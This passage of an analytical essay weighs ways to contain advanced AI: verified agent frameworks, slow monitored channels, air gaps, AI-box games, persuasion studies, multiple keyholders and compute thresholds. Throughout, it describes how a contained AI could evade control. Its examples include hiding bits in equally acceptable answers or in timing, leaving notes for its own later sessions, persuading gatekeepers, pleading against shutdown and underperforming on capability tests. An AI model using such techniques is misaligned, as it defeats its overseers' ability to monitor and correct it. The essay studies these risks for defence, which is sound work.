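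The impossibility proof doesn't rule out a safe box that offers no harmful actions, because the proof's program, HaltHarm, needs the instruction HarmHumans. In such a box, HaltHarm can still run *T*, but it can't cause harm if *T* stops. It is still impossible to tell in general whether *T* will stop, but the answer no longer affects anyone's safety. Rice's theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns properties that some programs have and others lack, and no program in this box can cause harm. Safety then depends on whether people can build a box whose actions are all harmless.

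### Assuming that the AI might do anything

AI agents usually act through a framework, which is ordinary software that receives a model's requests and then opens files, runs tools or contacts other computers. Moon and Varshney aim to prove that the framework is safe without proving anything about the AI. They write the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI by a procedure with no contents, called a havoc oracle. Because nothing specifies what this procedure does, the proof has to hold for every action it could return.

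A toy example shows how this works. Suppose a contained AI can make only three kinds of request:

| Request | What the framework does |
|---|---|
| Read(*n*) | Opens document *n* for the AI if *n* is a whole number from 1 to 100, and otherwise does nothing |
| Reply(*text*) | Shows the text to the gatekeeper if it has at most 200 characters and the AI has sent fewer than ten replies in this session, and otherwise does nothing |
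| Stop | Ends the session |

The keepers want to be sure that the AI never opens a document outside the library, never shows a reply longer than 200 characters and never shows more than ten replies in a session. When the session starts, the AI has opened and shown nothing, so it has broken no rule. If it has broken no rule so far, its next request can't break one either. If the request is Read, the framework opens a document only if its number is from 1 to 100. If it is Reply, the framework shows the reply only if it is no longer than 200 characters and fewer than ten replies have been shown. If it is Stop, the framework opens and shows nothing. The same reasoning applies to each later request, so the AI breaks no rule before the session ends.

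These few lines cover every possible AI, however intelligent. With the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, there are more than 10<sup>395</sup> different replies of 200 characters, and the proof covers them all because it depends only on their length. A superintelligence might understand the framework better than its programmers do, but it can still only choose another Read, Reply or Stop.

### The conditions of the theorem

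Real frameworks are too complicated to check by hand in this way, so Moon and Varshney compare two descriptions of the framework. One is a short abstract model of how it ought to behave. The other is a detailed working model of the software. They write the safety policy as a statement

Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′),

which relates the state before a request (*s*), the request (*a*), the resulting event at the boundary (*e*) and the state afterwards (*s*′). In the toy example, if *s* records ten replies and *a* is another Reply, the policy requires *e* to be "nothing shown". Their theorem has two conditions:

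- The abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
- The detailed model starts in a state that matches the abstract one, and each step it can take matches some abstract step for the same request. Whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

If both conditions hold, the detailed model satisfies the policy whatever the AI does. The two models start in matching states, and for any sequence of requests, each step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract model. Every abstract step satisfies the policy, so every detailed step does too.

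Dafny can check both conditions, but it cannot check a further one that must hold before the result applies to a real computer. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It requires every effect that the AI can have on the outside world to pass through the verified interface and appear in the model as an event. In the toy example, the three requests are harmless only if the AI has no other way to act. If the AI can also reach a network connection on the same computer without going through the framework, the proof is still valid but does not cover what the AI sends over that connection.

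Meeting this condition is ordinary security work, and mistakes are possible. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, that went unnoticed for almost a decade and could give a program powers it was not supposed to have. Verifying the framework does not remove such a flaw, because the flaw is in the software underneath. Moon and Varshney recommend keeping the usual isolation measures beneath the verified layer. Yudkowsky's claim that every complicated box has a flaw therefore still holds, but it applies to fewer parts of the box.

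To show that the method works on existing software, Moon and Varshney applied it to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. Their interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. They used AI models to write the specifications and proofs for two example agents in a total of four runs, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each route through the software. When they tested the finished program with permitted and forbidden requests, it carried out only the permitted ones.

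The less the interface allows, the stronger the result. Suppose the keepers add a fourth request to the toy example, Run(*command*), which carries out any command on the computer. They could still prove that the AI makes only four kinds of request, but the proof would be almost worthless, because one of the four can do nearly anything. Many of today's AI agents can make such a request, since running code is a large part of what makes them useful.

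Alfonseca and colleagues make a related objection to formal verification, the practice of proving properties of programs. They argue that its methods suit only narrow tasks such as scheduling trains, whereas people want a superintelligence to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change, for which it would need rich information and powerful tools. This is a persuasive objection to verifying the superintelligence itself. It is a weaker objection to verifying the framework, because even a very complicated AI can have a simple interface, and it can read a great deal without being able to do much. But an AI that can only read and reply would have to rely on the people who read its replies to fight an epidemic.

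### From one kernel to 123 libraries

PocketFlow is tiny compared with the software a real box needs. Until recently, proofs took so much work that verified software stayed small. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 2,000 person-years.

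Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs many unusual inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

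The researchers turned existing tests into statements to prove. A proof covers every input, whereas a test of this kind can try billions and still miss the rare one that causes a crash, as Yudkowsky warned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes (the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits).

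Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs, because a program that has bugs can't be proved free of them. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. Finding them may matter as much for a box as the proofs, since each bug was a possible weakness in software that people already relied on.

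A proof of 180 million lines is too long for anyone to read, but a program called a proof checker can check it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the AI try again. The checker itself is small enough for people to examine closely. This partly answers Carlsmith's worry about relying on AIs that might be plotting against their owners. An untrusted AI could write the proofs for its own successor's box, and its keepers would have to trust only the checker and the statement the AI had proved. A hostile AI might look for a bug in the checker, but the keepers could run the proof through several checkers written by different people. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that mathematicians have already done this with Claude's proof of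 the Riemann hypothesis, which six checkers accepted.

The comparison with seL4 makes the advance look somewhat larger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs mostly show that a program will not crash. A program that never crashes can still send a secret file to the wrong person. Memory errors are among the most common ways for attackers to take over a computer, so ruling them out removes many of a box's vulnerabilities, but it does not show that the box blocks forbidden actions. Showing that requires combining proofs like these with a policy like Moon and Varshney's, for all the software that the AI can reach.

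Others are reducing the amount of software that people must take on trust. Moon and Varshney's result depends on the program that translates verified Dafny into Python, the language in which the framework runs, and a mistake in the translation could invalidate the result. Verifying the finished machine code, as the library proofs do, is one way to avoid this problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program of this kind from start to finish on x86, the family of chips in most servers and many personal computers. The library proofs used RISC-V, a simpler and much less common design.

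These advances weaken the argument that every box must contain a fatal flaw because all software does. The defect rate in CS 161 describes code that people have tested but not verified. By late 2026 it had become realistic to verify a small framework and many of the libraries it uses. It is less clear whether anyone could verify everything around a modern AI. The library proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, and a modern AI runs on thousands of chips at once.

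### Hardware

A proof about software describes an ideal computer. In the toy example, the framework stores the number of replies in memory and relies on it being unchanged later. Ten in binary is 1010. If a stray particle from space or a faulty chip flips the first bit, the number becomes 0010, which is two, and the framework will show eight replies too many even though the proof is still correct. The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware works, and Moon and Varshney leave out hardware faults, timing and side channels.

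Accidents of this kind are rare, and engineers can guard against them by storing the number three times and taking a majority vote. Covert channels are harder to exclude. The toy AI may read any of the 100 documents in any order. Anyone outside who can detect which document it has opened, for instance from disk activity, learns between six and seven bits from each request. The AI still obeys the policy, which covers only documents and replies. Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every such channel also applies to verified software, because a proof covers only the effects included in its model.

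### Errors in the specification

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, choosing what to prove and what to assume is becoming the difficult part.

Such mistakes are common even in mathematics, where the goal is usually much clearer than "keep the AI from doing harm". When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers in October 2026, about 38 of the 290 computer-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown. A reader who knew only that a checker had accepted the file could not have known about the mismatch.

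Moon and Varshney met a similar problem. For one of the two agents, their standard template had no suitable place to record an important kind of action. In some runs, the AI that wrote the specification left the nearest equivalent blank, so the safety rule applied to an empty record, and Dafny accepted it. In the toy example, "Every reply in the log has at most 200 characters" would likewise be true if the framework never wrote anything in the log, however long the replies on the screen were.

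They had taken precautions against worthless specifications. The AI normally wrote the safety rules without seeing the software, so that it could not simply describe what the software already did. The empty record appeared in comparison runs where the AI could see the code. They also put deliberate mistakes into each proof and required Dafny to reject the altered version. The faulty specification passed these checks, and they now propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can actually happen. That would catch this error but not every error. If somebody adds a list of staff passwords to the library as document 57, the policy allows the toy AI to read it, and no check of the policy's logic would reveal the problem.

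The best protection is probably a policy short enough for many people to read and argue about. The toy policy takes one sentence, but a policy for an AI that runs a laboratory or writes software would take many pages, so it would have more room for mistakes and fewer people would be willing to read it closely.

### What people do with a permitted answer

Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee because judging them requires interpreting the AI's words. Their framework can check where a message goes, how long it is and how many came before it. In the toy example, the AI has ten replies of 200 characters each, which is enough for a recipe, a bribe or a threat, and the gatekeeper who reads them can take actions other than Read, Reply and Stop.

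## Whether every message can be watched

A verified interface can limit the number and length of an AI's messages, but somebody still has to read them and decide what to do. The usual plan is monitored communication, in which the AI runs on a computer with no network link and sends everything out along one slow line. A separate machine that the AI cannot alter keeps a copy of every message, and a person or a program reads each one before anybody acts on it.

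The slow line limits how much the AI can send, and the log lets people go back to a message that seemed harmless at the time, but whoever reads the messages has the hardest job.

### What a slow line keeps in

Suppose an AI's weights take up one terabyte, or 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, and the line carries one kilobyte (1,000 bytes) per second. Sending the weights would take

10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> seconds,

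which is about 32 years. Most other things an AI might want to send are much smaller:

| What the AI sends | Size | Time at one kilobyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 32 years |
| Weights of a small model | 1 gigabyte | 12 days |
| A long book | 1 megabyte | 17 minutes |
| A page of instructions | 3 kilobytes | 3 seconds |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |

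A line this slow makes it very hard to copy a large model out of the box. Storing each weight less precisely, however, might shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the time from 32 years to eight. The limit must also apply to the combined traffic on all lines out of the box. If the AI talks to a thousand people at once, each over a separate one-kilobyte-per-second line, and somebody collects the pieces, the whole terabyte could leave in 12 days.

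Even one kilobyte per second is far more than a person can read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads about 25 characters a second, so keeping up would take 40 people reading at the same time, or 120 people in eight-hour shifts to cover the whole day. For one person at a time to read everything, the line must be 40 times slower. Sending out the AI's weights would then take more than 1,200 years, but sending the page of instructions would take only two minutes.

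### Hidden bits in acceptable answers

A keeper who reads all the messages can still miss information hidden in them. Suppose the keeper asks the AI to suggest a date for maintenance work, and eight dates would be equally good. Whichever one the AI picks, the keeper sees a sensible answer. But someone outside who has agreed with the AI on what each date means learns which of eight messages it chose to send. Since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, the answer carries three hidden bits.

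With 86 such answers, the AI could send 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit key. Sending a terabyte of weights the same way would take about 2.7 trillion answers, or some 85,000 years at one answer per second. Lampson's compromise of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate therefore works well for weights but badly for keys.

The keepers can close this channel by asking for all eight dates and rolling a die to choose one. But they must be able to tell that the eight are equally good, which is easy for dates and much harder for computer programs or molecules. Ordinary prose can hide even more information. If every ten words of a 1,000-word answer include one free choice between two equally good words, the answer can carry 100 hidden bits. The timing of an answer can also carry information, unless the keepers release answers on a fixed schedule.

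Information hidden in a message is useless unless somebody outside knows how to read it. A contained AI is therefore safer if its messages reach only a few trusted people than if they appear on a public website, where a copy of the same AI might interpret them.

The AI needs no secret code or accomplice to try to influence the person reading its messages. "The cooling system is about to fail, so please don't shut me down tonight" would take less than a tenth of a second to send, and it might be true. The objection that an AI may need very little bandwidth is correct for advice, passwords and recipes. Limiting bandwidth prevents only harms that need a lot of data, such as copying a big model or sending out a stolen database.

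### An air gap that people carry things across

People who keep an AI off the network still have to bring it data and take away its results. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) examines systems whose connections change over time and what a defender misses by inspecting them at a single moment.

In a small example, computers A and B are inside the box and C and D are outside it. Cables join A to B and C to D in even-numbered minutes, and A to C and B to D in odd-numbered minutes. An inspector who arrives in an even-numbered minute finds no cable between the box and the outside. But a message can go from A to B in that minute and from B to D, outside the box, in the next.

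Takashita simulated the same idea with 16,384 computers whose connections followed a cycle of 14 steps. The two halves of the network were connected at only one of those steps, but a defender had to block 8,192 links to keep them apart permanently. In general, if the halves connect at only one step in a cycle of *T*, a defender who watches *w* consecutive steps from a random starting point and blocks the links they see has a *w*/*T* chance of success, so watching seven of the 14 steps gives a 50% chance. Takashita's design was extreme. The effect is much smaller on the real internet, where two years of snapshots contained at most about twice as many crossing links as a single snapshot, after an adjustment for the internet's growth.

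An air gap is closer to the extreme design, but data can still cross it on storage devices. If a technician takes a 64-gigabyte memory stick out of the box every day, the stick can carry an average of about 740 kilobytes per second, even though it is never plugged into both sides at once. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in 16 days. A slow line therefore protects the weights only if nobody also carries large storage devices in and out.

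The keepers have an advantage over the defender of the changing network because they decide when anything crosses. Takashita points out that they can inspect each device at transfer and reduce the work by making fewer transfers. Inspecting a device after somebody has plugged it in is too late. A check for network links would not have stopped Stuxnet, which came in on such a device.

Inspection works only if the inspector can understand what is on the device. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 81 years to read 64 gigabytes of text. A printed page holds around 3,000 characters, roughly one 20-millionth as much, so paper would be much safer for any result short enough to print. These rules also cover only the ways of moving data in or out that somebody has listed, but an isolated computer can leak information through sound, heat, light or radio waves.

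An AI can also leave messages for itself. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools and sort their effects into ten kinds. Six of the ten left something that would outlast the agent's working memory, such as saved code or a task scheduled for later. Removing every tool that reached the network would have closed none of these six routes. The agent made the classification itself, and it covers only one session, but it shows that someone who monitors only outgoing messages could miss notes that an AI leaves for its later sessions.

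### Programs as readers

Programs can read far more than people, so keepers might let a program read everything and have people check the messages it flags. Suppose an AI sends 10,000 messages a day, one in a million is harmful, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could check. But the team would see around 10,000 false alarms for each harmful message, and might be tired or bored when the real one came. A determined AI would also try to make its harmful messages look harmless.

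Manipulation is especially hard to recognise from text alone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and sometimes also told it to use manipulative techniques. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A program that counts manipulative phrases may therefore be a poor guide to which conversations are dangerous.

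In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

### The AI-box games

In 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI in two games to test the claim that a determined person can keep refusing to release one. His opponents, the gatekeepers, believed that no AI could talk them into releasing it. Each game took place in a private chat channel and lasted at least two hours. Yudkowsky would have paid $10 in one game and $20 in the other if the gatekeeper had not let him out, but both gatekeepers did.

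Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may ignore every argument. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must deliberately decide to release the AI, so being tricked into typing the wrong words does not count. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read the winning argument would insist that it would never have worked on them. He said only that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way".

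People later offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first and lost the other two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage, a later player, reported winning a game, then accepting the two highest bidders as opponents, partly to find out whether the win had been luck, and losing to both. Bloom and Multicore also list 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself, set no time limit, and won often but not always.

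Yudkowsky's three wins in five games show that some people can be talked into opening the box, and that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is weak evidence that none exists. But we can't infer much from them about how often a gatekeeper would give in. Three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% even if the opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, which they were not. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

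Some of the rules helped Yudkowsky, who played the AI. A gatekeeper could not consult a friend or leave the room, and if they tested the AI's cure for cancer, Yudkowsky decided whether it had worked. The gatekeepers also knew that he was not a real AI and that letting him out would endanger nobody. In other ways, his task was harder than a real AI's. He had only human abilities, and he did not win if a gatekeeper accepted the blueprint for a dangerous machine but left the box closed.

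Because the winning arguments are secret, nobody can check whether they would work on a trained guard with a real AI in the box, and such guards could not learn from the games how to resist them.

### How well AI persuades people

Controlled experiments now provide much better evidence about AI persuasion, though not about whether an AI could persuade someone to release it from containment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which all four AI models changed people's views on immigration more than the human persuasion used for comparison did.

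*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more, and AI by about 13 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the average for AI.

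The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can send. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Factual claims seemed to persuade people whether or not they were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

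This gives the keepers a reason to slow the line down even when they are not worried about the weights. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by almost ten points. It sent about 55 words every 92 seconds, or roughly 3.6 characters a second. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take almost 9,000 years to send, but the AI could still argue as persuasively as a champion debater.

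Much of the persuasion also wears off. When the participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A compulsory wait before anyone can open the box might therefore help, provided the AI cannot keep arguing during the wait.

Letting an AI out of containment is an action, and how much an AI changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with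 the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. If gatekeepers behave similarly, the main worry is one who already thinks the AI deserves more freedom, and a survey that looks for sudden changes of opinion might miss that person.

All these people were in conversations that were openly about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or about one percentage point of support. A single open attempt at persuasion shifted them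 by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The main reason was a lack of opportunity, since the chatbot never mentioned a basic income to 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A contained AI would probably have more opportunities, because its confinement is a natural subject to discuss with the people who manage it.

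Warning gatekeepers beforehand could also help them prepare. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on people about to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Some saw only a label saying the text was AI-generated, while others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intention to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. A gatekeeper, however, would know only that the AI might try to get out, and would have no reliable statement of what it was trying to achieve in a particular message.

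Nobody in these experiments had to break a rule, and agreeing with a policy or signing a petition takes little effort. A gatekeeper who lets the AI out may lose their job and knows that the result could be catastrophic, so a shift of 13 points on an opinion scale does not mean that 13% of gatekeepers would do it. The experiments might also understate the danger. Most conversations lasted only minutes, while a gatekeeper might talk to the same AI for years, and a superintelligence could be far more persuasive than the models tested. The chance that a trained gatekeeper would give in is therefore still unknown.

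### Several keyholders

According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require the AI to persuade several people, which they expect would leave it only a "vanishingly small" chance of success.

Suppose five people hold keys, the box opens only if all five agree, and each has a 20% chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent, the chance that the AI persuades them all is

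0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,100. But if a single argument either sways all five or sways none, the chance is 20%, the same as with one keyholder.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the table below, each keyholder's total chance of giving in is always 20%. Part of that chance comes from an argument that works on everybody, and the rest is independent for each keyholder.

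| Chance that one argument sways all five | Chance that the box opens |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% |

Even a one in 100 chance that some argument would persuade everyone matters far more than the chance that five people give in separately. Adding more people would hardly help, as with Turchin's layers.

The keepers should therefore make the keyholders' decisions as independent as possible. Choosing people with different backgrounds might not be enough, since AI out-persuaded humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. People also influence one another. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) had participants talk with one AI that argued for a position and another that pretended to be persuaded, and found that people tended to follow the second AI. If the first keyholder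 has a 20% chance of giving in, and each of the others has a 50% chance once they know that everyone before them has agreed, the chance that all five give in is 0.2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 1.25%. That is almost 40 times the figure for independent keyholders. It would be safer if the keyholders did not know how the others had decided, and if the AI did not know who some of them were.

Convenience can also weaken the arrangement. If each keyholder is available 95% of the time, all five are available together only about 77% of the time, so an organisation might decide that any three keys are enough. If the keyholders decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is 5.8%, about 180 times the chance that all five do.

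A person who refuses to help the AI can be more useful than a lock, because the person can report the attempt. Suppose each of the five keyholders has a 20% chance of giving in, a 40% chance of refusing and reporting the AI, and a 40% chance of refusing without telling anybody. If the AI approaches all five and their decisions are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one reports it. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim that an AI is more likely to be caught if it relies on persuasion. An argument that persuaded everyone would remove this advantage too, because people who agree with the AI have no reason to report it.

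In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested a game in which a committee of gatekeepers could tell each other, truthfully or not, about secret conversations with the AI. He had no time to run it, so he left it to others. A modern version with AI models, trained keyholders and a real penalty for opening the box would be a much better test than another opinion survey.

The keys also protect only what is locked. Like Alice, the keyholders might build a machine the AI has designed, which would let the AI act through them without anyone needing a key.

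## Whether the world's large computers can be supervised

An AI that persuades someone to release it still needs a computer to run on, and training a powerful new AI takes a great many computers. Supervising the world's computers could therefore keep hardware from an escaped AI and stop people from building a dangerous one in secret. It looks much better suited to preventing secret development than to stopping an escaped AI.

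Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chips can't be copied like files. They also use a lot of electricity. The H100, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes, so the power company would know about it.

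A data center's electricity bill does not show what its chips are computing. The operators could be training a new model or answering questions with an old one, so supervisors need a rule about how people use the chips as well as a list of where the chips are.

### How a compute threshold works

The usual rule is a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which people must declare a training run, open it to inspection or not carry it out. The threshold is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

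Suppose governments forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's advertised maximum. With 10,000 chips, a run of that size takes

10<sup>25</sup> / (10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips it takes 290 days, and with 100 chips almost eight years. Inspectors who find every site with at least 1,000 chips therefore don't make a secret run impossible, but they make it so slow that there is plenty of time to discover it in other ways.

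Suppose researchers find a training method ten times as efficient. The same model then needs only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so 1,000 chips can train it in 29 days. The run is legal because its compute is a tenth of the threshold, but it produces the model that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

The concern is how capable an AI becomes, but people cannot limit that directly, so a threshold limits the computing used to train it. Before training begins, inspectors can calculate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they will be used. They can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and it might do badly on purpose, as Carlsmith pointed out.

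### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built the fullest proposal for such supervision around two thresholds. The United States and China would lead a coalition that applied these rules everywhere:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
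| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the agreement would forbid new training runs of that size but let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

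Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, a small laboratory could use them to pass the lower threshold in 18 days, breaking the approval rule without inspectors noticing. It would need five years to reach the upper threshold and break the ban.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, surprise inspections and informants. Scher and colleagues argue that this work is needed even though new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A run on about 290 chips could reach the upper threshold in 100 days. If the world had ten million chips and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the remaining 10,000 would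 be enough for 34 such runs at once.

Inspectors at the monitored facilities would check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). They would need regular physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking and allow fewer visits.

The agreement would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the checks. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

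Secret projects also need staff, any of whom might talk. If a project employs 50 people and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64% in the first year and 95% within three. A government that chose its researchers for loyalty and watched them closely could make this much less likely, so informants are a greater threat to a company than to a secretive state.

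The agreement does much less about a country that breaks it openly. It leaves existing chips in use, so a country with 100,000 of them could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. Sanctions rarely work that fast, and Scher and colleagues would also allow members to disrupt the project. They acknowledge that destroying the chips and the means of making them might give the rest of the world a decade or more to respond. They decided against it because people would lose today's AI services and a harsher agreement would be harder to reach.

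Even the milder agreement has little political support. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the will to adopt it did not exist. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The United States could stop alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that this would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They suggest proceeding in stages, starting with sharing information.

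### Securing chips without stopping AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a narrower plan. It would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states but would not cap training by the leading powers. The paper expects those powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. Governments would record sales of high-end chips, license their export, inspect buyers, and use features built into the chips to confirm their location and disable smuggled ones.

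This plan is easier to start because a government can control exports without first reaching an agreement with its main rival. But it leaves a large gap in containment, since a licensed company could use properly registered chips, all in their proper locations, to train an AI that nobody can control.

Both plans require a reliable way to locate chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is a poor choice because people can fake the signals, which often don't get through the walls of a data centre. The alternative is for a trusted server, called a landmark, to send the chip a message and time the reply.

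Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but even a superintelligence couldn't make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater were looking for barriers of this kind.

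Signals travel slower than light in empty space and rarely take a straight route, so even an honest chip looks farther away than it is. The method therefore needs landmarks fairly close to the chips. It must also confirm that the reply came from the right chip. The chip usually proves its identity with a secret key, but Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it is unknown whether it could distinguish between millions of chips.

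In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most careful assessment of these methods so far. *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that an independent body run a system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that this would be affordable, produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But it also finds significant shortcomings that it says policymakers have largely overlooked.

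Even a perfect check of a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also objects that owners could disable the messages or route them through other computers. This objection is weaker against timed messages, because a detour adds delay and inspectors would have a reason to visit a chip that stops replying.

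### Chip controls in late 2026

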